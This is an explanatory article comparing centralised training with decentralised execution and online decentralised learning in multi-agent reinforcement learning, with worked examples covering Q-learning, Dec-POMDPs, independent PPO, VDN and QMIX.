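# Online decentralised learning and centralised training with decentralised execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning

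## Agents that learn in a shared environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of how several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment. The agents may be traffic signals along a road, robots in a warehouse or transmitters that share a radio band. How well one agent's actions work depends on what the others do, and they are usually learning at the same time.

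In centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), engineers first train the agents together, typically in a simulator, which generates experience on demand and can be reset or run in many copies. Training may draw on everything that any agent sees or does, but afterwards each agent acts only on its own observations. In online decentralised learning, there is no earlier training phase, and each agent learns from its own stream of data while the real system is running. CTDE is the dominant model in research and applications, according to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025). The two schemes differ both in who shares information and in when the learning happens, so a comparison that doesn't separate these differences is hard to interpret.

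### Learning with a single agent

At each step, a single agent in state *s* takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r* and moves to the next state *s′*. If the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy collects a lot of reward over the long run. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less.

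Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides the methods into value-based and policy gradient ones. Q-learning is the best-known value-based method. It keeps a table of Q-values, where Q(*s*, *a*) estimates the long-run reward of taking action *a* in state *s*, and corrects one entry after every step:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)$$

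The target *y* is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action *b* in the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between this target and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the old estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best next Q-value is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, the difference is 1.5, and the entry moves from 4 to 4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 4.15. For a single agent that sees the full state, explores enough and gradually lowers its learning rate, these estimates converge to the correct values.

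Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy π has parameters ψ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the simplest method of this family, REINFORCE, changes them after each episode by

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha\,\gamma^{t}\,G\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

for every step *t* of the episode. *G* is the discounted reward that followed the action. The gradient term points in the direction that makes action *a* more likely in state *s*, so actions with high returns become more common. Because *G* varies a good deal from one episode to the next, many algorithms replace it with a learned value estimate, the critic. With one agent there is little to say about what the critic should take as input. With several, it matters a great deal whether it takes in one agent's information or everyone's.

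### Stochastic games, and a team of two

The standard model for several agents is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It consists of a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function T(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor and a distribution over starting states. All agents observe the state and then act simultaneously. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) compares this model with the MDP symbol by symbol and finds only two substitutions. A joint action, with one component per agent, replaces the single action, and a list of rewards replaces the single reward. The agents' rewards may be opposed, as in chess, identical, as in a team, or anything in between.

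A stochastic game with only one state is an ordinary game that the agents play repeatedly. In a simple example, two controllers each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice. They form a team, so each cell of the payoff table holds one number, the reward that both receive.

| | Controller 2 chooses A | Controller 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller 1 chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Controller 1 chooses B** | 0 | 6 |

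An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Both controllers choosing A is an equilibrium, because if either one switched to B, the shared reward would fall from 10 to 0. Both choosing B is also an equilibrium, because if either one switched to A, the reward would fall from 6 to 0. Mismatched choices are not equilibria, because either controller can raise the reward by switching to match the other. The team optimum is the set of policies with the highest shared reward, which here is both controllers choosing A.

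Every team optimum is an equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán proves this by noting that if an agent could gain by deviating, the shared reward would rise too, so the starting point would not have been the optimum. But an equilibrium need not be a team optimum, and its reward can fall short of the optimum by any amount. If the 10 in the table were raised to a million, both agents choosing B would still be an equilibrium. The agents' interests don't conflict in this game. The poor outcome persists because leaving it requires two simultaneous changes, and each controller can make only one of them.

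A central planner who issues joint actions avoids this difficulty by reading the table and telling both agents to choose A. More generally, when everyone observes the full state, a team's stochastic game is an MDP whose actions are the joint actions. Garrido-Merchán warns against reading too much into this equivalence. If both matching choices gave a reward of 10, a planner could pick either one. But two controllers that each chose their part of some optimal pair might choose actions that don't match and receive 0, unless they shared a convention for breaking the tie.

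### When each agent sees only part of the state

A warehouse robot sees only its own aisle. The usual model for a team of agents with such limited views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has the agents, states, actions and transition rule of a stochastic game, but all agents share a single reward. It also has a set of possible observations for each agent and a rule that gives the probability of each combination of observations, given the joint action and the resulting state. The definition also includes a finite horizon or a discount factor.

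In a stochastic game, an agent's policy can map the current state to an action. In a Dec-POMDP, the agent never receives the state, so its policy maps its own history of actions and observations to an action. Policies that use only the latest observation are easier to find, but Amato notes that they can be arbitrarily worse.

A single agent with a partial view of its environment can summarise its history as a belief, a probability for each possible state, and plan from that. When there are two agents, agent 1 must also predict agent 2's action to predict what happens next, and that action depends on observations agent 1 has not seen. A belief about the state alone is therefore not enough, and in general neither is any other finite summary of the history.

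Garrido-Merchán gives a small example of what a team can lose when its agents act separately on private information. A victim is behind one of two doors with equal probability. Each of two rescuers receives a private signal that is right 80% of the time and must then enter a door. The team scores 10 if both enter the right door and −10 if both enter the wrong one. A planner who saw both signals and sent the pair together would average 6.0. If the team loses 2 when the rescuers split up, their best policy without sharing signals is for each to follow their own, which averages 5.36. If it loses 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best policy is to ignore them and always enter the same agreed door, which averages 0. The penalty for splitting up therefore determines whether the rescuers should use their signals, even though the signals are equally accurate in both cases.

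The number of policies also grows rapidly with the horizon. With two observations and two actions per agent, a deterministic policy over three steps chooses an action for each of seven possible observation histories, which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs for two agents. A fourth step raises the number of pairs to just over a billion. When the horizon is finite and shorter than the number of states, an optimal policy for an MDP can be found in polynomial time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) proved that the same problem for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to write down and check. Because NEXP is known to be strictly larger than the polynomial-time class, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP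 exactly, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

The proof shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether an enormous square grid can be filled with tiles so that all neighbours match. The environment picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent. Each agent names a tile, and the team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to the same correct tiling. Neither agent knows which position the other received, so the team can be sure of never losing a point only if both policies contain the same complete solution to the puzzle.

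This is a worst-case result about exact planning with a known model, whereas learning algorithms produce approximate policies. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes of team problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to polynomial time, including goal-directed problems in which the agents' transitions and observations are independent.

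### Why several learners are harder than one

Hold the other agents' policies fixed and a single agent in a stochastic game is back in an ordinary MDP. Its transition probabilities are averages over what the others might do:

$$T_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \Big[\prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)\Big]\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions. Q-learning would work here just as it does for one agent. But the others' policies πⱼ sit inside the formula, and when those agents learn, the policies change and the transition probabilities change with them. This is non-stationarity. A traffic signal may have learned to turn green early because its neighbour held cars back; once the neighbour stops doing that, the first signal's experience describes a road that no longer exists. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2023), in *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning*,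 describe agents in this position as optimising against a "moving target". The single-agent convergence guarantee no longer applies, and no amount of careful programming restores it, because the assumption behind it is false.

Teams also face the problem of credit assignment. If ten agents share one reward, the nine that acted well receive the same reward as the one that made a mistake. An agent that tries a good new action just as a teammate makes a mistake will see the reward drop and lower its estimate of that action.

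Treating the whole team as a single learner that chooses joint actions would avoid non-stationarity, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions, and a table of Q-values needs that many entries for every state. Ten separate tables need a total of 50 entries per state. The number of states grows in the same way when each agent has its own local state, as Etesami points out in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026). Learning separately keeps the tables small but makes each agent's environment non-stationary, because the other agents are also learning. Much of the field's algorithm design is aimed at reducing both problems.

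### Two separate questions

Agents may or may not pool information while they learn, and they may learn before the system goes into operation or while it is operating. These choices are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | Learning before operation | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents pool information** | CTDE; centralised control with advance training | Centralised control that learns on the live system |
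| **Each agent uses only its own data** | Decentralised training in a simulator | Online decentralised learning |

Centralised control appears twice because the term mainly describes how the system runs. One controller receives all observations and chooses all actions for as long as the system operates, whether it learned to do so in advance or is still learning. It needs a constant link to every agent, whereas CTDE needs that link only during training.

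Amato instead divides methods into centralised training and execution, CTDE, and decentralised training and execution. The last category covers both cells of the bottom row, which can easily cause confusion. For example, each agent in the decentralised variant in *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns separately, but inside the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a video-game benchmark. Because the centrally trained variant practises in the same game, comparing the two tests only the value of pooling. It doesn't test how either would perform if it had to learn on a working system.

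The label "decentralised" is ambiguous in other ways. It sometimes refers to agents that exchange gradients or parameters with their neighbours, which *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026) distinguishes from learning with no shared training signal. Amato prefers to call such exchange distributed or networked learning, and it falls between the two rows of the table. Parameter sharing, where several agents use and update one neural network, belongs in the top row even when each agent otherwise runs its own single-agent algorithm, because the network learns from all the agents' data.

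Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2022), in *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games*, place their work in the bottom right cell and state that it is not CTDE, because their agents have no model, simulator or stored dataset and learn only from data that they encounter during play and do not share. Etesami's algorithm also belongs in that cell, since each player sees its own local state, action and payoff, and updates after every step of one continuing run.

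When agents learn on a live system, their mistakes also have real and lasting effects, whereas a failed experiment in a simulator only uses computing time and the next episode starts afresh. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, observe that agents learning in a stochastic game change the state of the system, which affects their later costs. For example, if a traffic signal runs a bad timing plan as an experiment at 8:00 a.m., the resulting queue is still there at 8:30.

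## What each scheme assumes about information and access

Whether a learning method could run on a working road network depends on what data it needs and when it needs them.

### Centralised training with decentralised execution

Amato separates the agent, which chooses actions, from the algorithm, which updates the agents' policies. In CTDE the two work from very different information. At each step of training, agent *i* has its own history *h*ᵢ, takes an action *a*ᵢ and receives an observation *o*ᵢ. The algorithm receives the histories, actions and observations of all the agents, together with the joint reward and sometimes the hidden state. It may therefore train a critic that takes in everything, but each policy must have the form

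$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i)$$

so that the agent can still use it when the other inputs are gone. A traffic signal might learn with the help of a critic that takes in every queue in the city. Once installed, it has only its own detectors.

There is little agreement beyond this core. Amato calls the idea "quite vague" and knows of no formal definition, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as a design principle that many different algorithms follow. Amato counts as CTDE any method that learns using information or coordination that is unavailable during execution. *ACPO* (2026) defines it more narrowly, requiring each agent to have a separate policy during training as well as execution.

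The two definitions differ on teacher-student methods, which first train one policy on everyone's information and then train separate agents to imitate it. Amato includes these methods in CTDE, while *ACPO* puts them in a separate category. They need care because most centralised policies have no decentralised equivalent. In Amato's example of four agents, each with four actions and five observations, over ten steps, the number of possible decentralised joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of centralised ones has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits. The students have to find a substitute for the teacher's policy in the far smaller decentralised set.

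The idea of training a team centrally is older than multi-agent reinforcement learning. Amato traces it to the team decision theory of Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner in the 1950s and 1960s, which derived a solution for a whole team and then gave each member a part of it. Research on Dec-POMDPs did the same in planning, where a planner with a complete model computed all the policies and the agents carried them out separately. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applied this arrangement to deep neural networks and credited it to the planning literature. Its agents could communicate without restriction while learning, and could still communicate during decentralised execution, but only through a limited-bandwidth channel. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) argued that the scheme is practical because learning can often take place in a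 simulator or laboratory, where extra information is available and agents can communicate without restriction. It also acknowledged that in some settings the learning itself may have to be decentralised.

Descriptions of CTDE often say that the agents train "offline". In *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, they do so in a centralised simulator. The term can be confusing because offline reinforcement learning usually means learning from a fixed dataset. Amato uses "offline" only to mean training somewhere other than the system where the agents will later act. The agents still generate new data during this training. If a traffic signal's policy changes after an hour of training, the simulator can immediately produce the traffic that results from the new policy, but a file of last year's detector readings cannot.

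CTDE has a separate training phase by definition, but central learning doesn't require one. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (Benjamin and Abate, 2023) includes a centralised learner that works on a running system. One agent estimates the Q-values and sends each new policy to all the others, which then act on their own local states.

### Online decentralised learning

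In their work on mean-field games, Yongacoglu and colleagues state the conditions for online decentralised learning more precisely than anyone has stated those for CTDE. Each agent has no model, simulator or stored dataset, doesn't share its data stream, and can't see the other agents' policies or actions. Without a simulator, it can't choose the order in which situations arise. An engineer can set a simulated junction to forty waiting cars as often as necessary, but a signal on a real road can learn about such a queue only when one forms.

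Formally, everything that agent *i* knows at time *t* is in the list

$$h_t^i = \big(\nu_0,\; (y_k^i, a_k^i, c_k^i)_{k<t},\; y_t^i\big)$$

where ν₀ is the distribution of starting states and, for each earlier step *k*, *y* is what the agent observed, *a* is what it did and *c* is the cost that followed. The last entry is its current observation. (Control theorists tend to minimise costs where computer scientists maximise rewards.) The agent learns the size of each cost but not the formula behind it. Both its policy and its learning rule have to work from this list, whereas in CTDE only the policy faces such a restriction.

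The two schemes also need a reward at different times. CTDE agents need one only during training, because they stop learning afterwards. An online learner needs one for as long as it learns, so the reward has to be something it can measure in the field. A traffic signal can easily measure the queue at its own junction, but it cannot measure the average delay across the city alone. Amato's version of decentralised training gives every agent's algorithm the joint reward, so a team learning this way on a live system would need some way to deliver that reward to each agent.

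The table lists the usual assumptions of each scheme. Decentralised training in a simulator has its own column because it limits information as online learning does but allows the same practical access as CTDE. The last column covers networked learners, which exchange messages with their neighbours.

| | CTDE, during training | Decentralised training in a simulator | Online decentralised learning | Online networked learning |
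|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Allowed, rarely used | Agents have none | None | None |
| **Simulator** | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| **Resets** | Usually | Usually | No | No |
| **Others' actions** | Yes | No | No | Only if neighbours send them |
| **Others' observations** | Yes | No | No | Only if neighbours send them |
| **Global state** | Often | Depends on the problem | Depends on the observation channel | Usually not |
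| **Reward signal** | Joint reward, needed only in training | Joint or own reward | Own reward, needed as long as learning lasts | Own reward, needed as long as learning lasts |
| **Shared parameters** | Allowed | No | No | Neighbours may pass on policies |
| **Synchronised updates** | Yes | Usually assumed | Often assumed, but avoidable | Usually, in rounds |
| **Communication** | Unrestricted | None | None | With neighbours |

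After training, a CTDE agent keeps only its policy, its own observations and any communication channel the designers built in.

Published definitions of decentralised learning don't always separate the two middle columns. *MARLEM* describes a fully decentralised option where each agent learns from its own stream of local observations and rewards. This resembles online learning, but the stream comes from a simulation. *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Su and Lu, 2024) uses a definition that bars agents from sharing actions, experiences or network parameters. The definition doesn't restrict where learning takes place, so an algorithm can satisfy it without ever having controlled a real system.

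### How much of the system an agent sees

An agent that learns alone may still see much of what the others do. Yongacoglu and colleagues distinguish four observation channels for mean-field games, in which the other agents affect each agent only through the mean field, the share of the population in each local state. One of their simulations, with 20 agents each in bad, medium or good health, shows how much the channels differ.

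Under global observability, each agent sees the health of every agent, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible observations. Under mean-field observability, it sees its own health and how many agents are in each condition, which gives 630 possible observations. Compressed observability replaces those counts with a coarse summary. In the simulation, the summary is whether at least 35% of the agents are in bad health, so there are six possible observations. Under local observability, an agent sees only its own health, so there are three. With three actions, an agent's Q-table would need more than ten billion values under global observability and nine under local observability.

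All four channels count as decentralised, and none reveals the other agents' actions, but some give an agent information it could hardly collect by itself. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe an agent that could rely on its own sensors or add information from nearby agents. A central body could also monitor everyone and broadcast a summary, as a navigation service does when it marks roads as having low, moderate or high congestion. Vehicles that learned their routes from such broadcasts would satisfy the definition of decentralised learning even though they all depended on one central service. Avoiding a single point of failure therefore depends on the observation channel as well as the learning rule.

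Agents may also deliberately discard information. With many agents and many local states, there are too many possible mean fields even for a table, and a learner may do better with a rough summary.

Much of the theory assumes that agents can observe a great deal. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2019), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, obtained their guarantees for agents that know only their own actions and costs but see the global state. Etesami requires much less information, since each player sees only its own local state and payoff, but he assumes that a player's next state depends only on its own current state and action. The other players can still affect its payoff in any way. Etesami suggests wireless communication and energy management as natural applications. Traffic signals would not satisfy this assumption, because the cars that one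 junction releases soon arrive at the next.

### Independent learners and joint-action learners

Seeing the state is different from seeing what the other agents do. Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier drew this distinction in 1998, when they separated independent learners from joint-action learners. Yongacoglu and colleagues, in their paper on unsynchronised Q-learning, express it as a difference in one term. When every agent sees the system state *x*, an independent learner's information grows at each step by

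$$h_{t+1}^i = (h_t^i,\; a_t^i,\; c_t^i,\; x_{t+1})$$

and a joint-action learner's information grows by

$$h_{t+1}^i = (h_t^i,\; \mathbf{a}_t,\; c_t^i,\; x_{t+1})$$

where the bold **a** contains everyone's actions.

In the game of two controllers, matching on A earns a reward of 10, matching on B earns 6 and a mismatch earns nothing. Suppose controller 2 chooses B 80% of the time. If controller 1 is an independent learner, it keeps one value per action, and these settle near 0.2 × 10 = 2 for A and 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for B. A joint-action learner keeps four values, one for each pair of actions, and learns that A earns 10 when the other controller matches it. Learning this doesn't make controller 2 choose A, so controller 1 should still choose B as long as controller 2 chooses it this often. But unlike the independent learner, the joint-action learner can distinguish a bad action from a good one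 that its partner failed to match.

Joint-action learners don't need a central trainer. Two warehouse robots that can watch each other move could learn this way on the job. This would not count as online decentralised learning, though, which doesn't let agents observe each other's actions. How much this restriction matters depends on the application, since agents can easily see a robot move but may not be able to see a competitor's bids.

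Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) point out in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* that independent learners are called "payoff-based" in control theory and "radically uncoupled" in game theory. Some authors also use "independent" for any agent that updates its policy in its own interest, whatever it can observe, so the paper on unsynchronised Q-learning recommends the term "local action learner".

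### Parameter sharing and independent PPO

Agents that share parameters can still behave differently, because each feeds its own history into the common network, and designers can add an agent's index number to its input to help the agents specialise. Amato counts parameter sharing as a form of CTDE, because decentralised agents could not share parameters while learning online. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) classifies algorithms by the information available in training and execution, and marks parameter sharing separately with a suffix. The suffix is helpful because an algorithm's name often doesn't indicate whether its agents share parameters.

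Independent PPO is the most important example. PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, is a policy gradient method that limits how much the policy can change in one update. In the independent version, each agent judges its latest action by

$$\hat{A}_i = r + \gamma \hat{V}_i(h_i') - \hat{V}_i(h_i)$$

where *V̂*ᵢ is the agent's critic and *h*ᵢ′ is its history one step later. If the result is positive, the action turned out better than the critic predicted, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat it. Apart from the reward, which the team has in common, nothing in this formula comes from outside the agent. Jiang and colleagues accordingly list independent PPO as a fully decentralised method.

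But the standard implementations share parameters, so all the agents have the same policy network and critic. Amato notes that the method's impressive benchmark results came from these implementations. If a hundred traffic signals learned this way on live roads, every signal would have to send its histories, actions and rewards, or gradients computed from them, to the computer that held the shared network after each batch of experience. That computer would then have to send new weights back. The signals would be pooling their data streams, which online decentralised learning rules out.

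Independent PPO with a separate network for each agent doesn't have this problem. It counts as decentralised training, and would also count as online learning if the agents ran it on the working system without first practising in a simulator. Jiang and colleagues' definition also rules out shared parameters, so their classification doesn't fit the shared-parameter version that most people run, though it is correct for separate networks.

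### Shared random seeds and learning in turns

Other methods exchange no data but still require the agents to coordinate, for example in how they use the replay buffer. This is a store of past experience from which deep Q-learning draws random samples. When agents sample independently, they learn from different moments at the same time, which makes learning unstable. Some early researchers disabled the buffer. A later solution has each agent label its experience by episode and time step, and gives all the agents the same buffer size and random seed. If one agent draws step 14 of episode 812, all the others draw their own records of that step too.

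Amato says agents can use this technique for decentralised learning, but he places it in a "gray area" between decentralised training and CTDE. It seems acceptable under the conditions of Yongacoglu and colleagues, who want minimal coordination after play begins, because engineers can install a common seed beforehand and the data streams stay private. A system that runs continuously has no episodes to number, but the agents could label their experience by clock time.

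Learning in turns is harder to classify. One agent learns while the others keep their policies fixed, so its environment is stationary, and then the next agent takes its turn. If they continue until no agent can improve, they have reached an equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues count MA2QL, a form of Q-learning that works this way, as fully decentralised. Amato counts learning in turns as CTDE because the agents have to know whose turn it is.

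The strength of Amato's objection depends on how a turn ends. If each agent learns until its values converge, it must communicate with the next agent to tell it to begin. If engineers schedule the turns in advance, the agents don't need to communicate. But each turn must then be long enough for the slowest learner, and with 52 agents and weekly turns, each agent would learn for only one week a year. MA2QL's convergence guarantee makes this worse, because it requires each agent to collect its data from scratch at every turn. The neural-network version drops that requirement because meeting it takes too much data.

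### The assumption that everyone learns in the same way

Even methods without turns, seeds or shared networks usually assume something about the other agents. Amato points out that all the decentralised methods in his text assume that the agents run the same algorithm and update at the same time on the same data, which he calls concurrent learning.

REINFORCE shows what the assumption achieves. Since each agent acts on its own history, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' separate probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and only one term of that sum contains agent *i*'s parameters ψᵢ:

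$$\nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \nabla_{\psi_i} \sum_j \log \pi_j(a_j \mid h_j) = \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

REINFORCE multiplies this gradient by the return, which is the same for the whole team, so each agent can compute its own part of the team's update from its own data. If all the agents update together after the same episodes, the result is identical to a central update and converges to a local optimum. This equivalence breaks if one signal updates every night and its neighbour every week, or if a different manufacturer's signal runs a different algorithm. The method may still work in those cases, but convergence to a local optimum is no longer guaranteed.

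Agents can easily change policies at the same times in a simulator, because one program runs them all, but on a live system somebody has to arrange it. Yongacoglu and colleagues observe that many earlier algorithms for independent learners depended on agreed times for changing policies, with every agent holding its policy fixed in between. Their own algorithm for mean-field games also divides time into common phases, each 25,000 steps long in the simulation with 20 agents. The agents may use different rules to pick a new policy, but they all pick at the same moments. Common phases are compatible with "minimal coordination", since the designers can fix them in advance, but they would be difficult to arrange among devices that different owners install at different times.

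Some newer algorithms avoid the requirement. An earlier version of Etesami's method needed a signal telling all players that an episode had ended. In the 2026 version, each player revises its model of its own transitions when its count of visits to some state and action reaches the next power of two, whatever the others are doing. The paper on unsynchronised Q-learning lets agents change their policies at different times and replaces the usual decreasing learning rate with a constant one. With a constant rate, old data lose influence faster, which is useful because other agents may have changed their behaviour since the data were collected. Each agent also randomly keeps its old policy some of the time, even when it has found a better one, so that the agents are less likely to change all at once.

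## The case for training together first

The first argument for CTDE is that agents can train in a simulator, where mistakes harm nobody and engineers can repeat any situation. A simulator also produces data faster than the real world. If simulated traffic runs 100 times faster than real traffic, 50 parallel copies produce about 5,000 days of traffic data, or nearly 14 years, every day.

The other argument for CTDE is that training need not exclude the other agents' observations just because the policies must later work without them.

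The StarCraft benchmark in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) shows how much more information can be available during training than during execution. Each fighting unit is a separate agent that sees only a small circle around itself, so it can't tell a distant teammate from a dead one. During training, the algorithm also receives the position and condition of every unit on the map. It can therefore connect one unit's retreat with the death of another that the retreating unit never saw. A training run takes 8 to 16 hours on one graphics card.

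All this assumes a simulator close enough to the real system. Even with a perfect simulator, the designer has to use information about all the agents to train policies that each need only one agent's history. Most methods do this either by splitting a joint value function into individual ones or by using a central critic to train separate policies.

### Adding up individual values

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that training one controller for the whole team, the obvious way to use pooled information, often left one agent idle in simple two-player tasks. They compare this to a two-player football team in which one player has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually does worse, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. Independent learners instead had trouble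 because each received rewards caused by a teammate it couldn't see.

Their alternative, the value decomposition network (VDN), gives each agent its own Q-network and assumes that the team's Q-value is the sum of the individual ones:

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

where **h** and **a** are the histories and actions of all the agents. The agents act in the simulator and store what happened. The algorithm then draws a stored step, asks each network for the value of the action its agent took, and adds the answers. It compares the total with the target

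$$y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a_i'} Q_i^-(h_i',a_i')$$

in which the minus sign marks an older copy of the networks, kept fixed for a while so that the target doesn't move at every step. Finally, it adjusts all the networks together to reduce the squared difference between the total and the target. No agent ever receives a reward of its own. The individual values are whatever numbers make the sum fit the team's reward, so they don't estimate any particular agent's return.

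Splitting the value this way means that the highest total is the sum of each agent's highest value, so the algorithm can find it without searching through the joint actions. The agents can also act separately after training. Each keeps its own network and picks the action with the highest value, and together they make the same choices as a central controller maximising the sum.

Later work named this property the individual-global-max condition:

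$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \big(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \ldots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\big)$$

The condition requires each agent's best action to be its part of the best joint action. Without it, a team could learn an accurate joint value and still act badly, because its members could not find the best joint action separately. A joint value that is the sum of the agents' individual values always satisfies the condition. However, the condition only concerns the learned values, so the agents may agree on the best joint action according to a joint value that is wrong.

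### When the sum gives the wrong answer

In the game of two controllers, matching on A earns 10, matching on B earns 6 and a mismatch earns nothing. A joint table has one entry for each pair of actions. Once the controllers have tried A together, the entry for that pair moves towards 10, unaffected by the other entries. Even if each controller plays B 80% of the time, both choose A on 4% of steps, so the best pair soon has the highest entry in the table. Each controller can then play its action from that pair.

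An additive fit has to describe the same four outcomes with one number per controller and action. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the result exactly for data that agents collect by acting independently. When all *n* agents see the state, the fitted values are

$$Q_i(a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[y(a_i,a_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\big[y(\mathbf{a})\big]$$

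apart from constants that cancel in the sum. The first term is the average target when agent *i* takes this action and the others behave as they did in the data. The second is a share of the overall average.

Suppose both controllers choose at random. Action A then earns 5 on average and action B earns 3, for an overall average of 4. Because there are two agents, we subtract half the overall average from each action's average, which gives each controller a value of 5 − 2 = 3 for A and 3 − 2 = 1 for B. The fitted totals are therefore 6 when both choose A, 4 when they choose different actions and 2 when both choose B. All three totals are incorrect, and they wrongly rank a mismatch above both choosing B, but both controllers still choose A.

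If each controller plays B 80% of the time, A and B earn 2 and 4.8 on average, as they did for the independent learner. The overall average is 4.24, and subtracting half of it gives each controller values of 2 − 2.12 = −0.12 for A and 4.8 − 2.12 = 2.68 for B. Both controllers now choose B. The algorithm has data on every joint action and its reward, including the 10 for both playing A, but a sum can't express that A is good only when the partner also plays it. The choice switches from A to B once the controllers play B more than 62.5% of the time.

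Wang and colleagues found that an additive fit can fail more severely when there are several steps, because each round of learning builds its targets from the previous fit. In one game with two agents and two states, training on uniformly random data made the values grow without limit for any discount factor above 0.8, and a neural VDN also diverged. They proved that if the agents mostly follow their current policy and explore little, there is a set of values that gives the optimal policy and stays the same from one round to the next. This guarantee is local, so it doesn't cover agents that start far from those values. In the A/B game, for example, two controllers that prefer B and explore 10% of the time each play B on 95% of steps. The next fit values A at 0.5 and B at 5.7, which strengthens their preference for B.

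### Monotonic mixing

A sum is more restrictive than the matching condition requires. QMIX, which first appeared in 2018, allows any function of the individual values that never falls when one of them rises:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

This is enough because, from any joint action, switching one agent to the action with its highest individual value can't lower that agent's value, so it can't lower the total either. Once every agent has switched, the joint action has the highest possible total.

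A mixing network takes in the individual values and outputs the total. Its weights can't be negative, so the total is monotonic in the individual values. Separate networks generate these weights from the global state, so the same individual values can produce different totals in different states. Rashid and colleagues don't feed the state into the mixing network directly because that would force the total to be monotonic in the state as well. The algorithm trains all the networks together on the same kind of squared error as VDN.

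Once training ends, engineers can discard the mixing network and the networks that generate its weights, since each agent needs only its own Q-network to act. Rashid and colleagues note that, during training, the mixing network could receive only the agents' action-values and send back gradients, which would suit a team with limited communication.

QMIX and VDN were compared on a two-step game. At the first step, agent 1 chooses which of two payoff tables the team will play next. In the first table, every outcome is worth 7. In the second, the team gets 0 if both agents choose A, 1 if their choices differ and 8 if both choose B. The agents explored completely at random. VDN learned a value of 6.51 for both agents choosing B in the second table, close to the 6.5 that the exact additive fit gives. It would have picked the right actions in that table, but because 6.51 is less than 7, it chose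 the first table and earned 7. QMIX learned the correct value of 8 and earned it.

QMIX still can't represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment, such as the A/B game. The table below gives the least-squares fit under each assumption.

| | Both A | Mismatch | Both B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joint table, any data that include all pairs** | 10 | 0 | 6 | A |
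| **Additive fit, random data** | 6 | 4 | 2 | A |
| **Additive fit, each plays B 80% of the time** | −0.24 | 2.56 | 5.36 | B |
| **Monotonic fit, random data** | 10 | 2 | 2 | A |
| **Monotonic fit, each plays B 80% of the time** | 1.11 | 1.11 | 6 | B |

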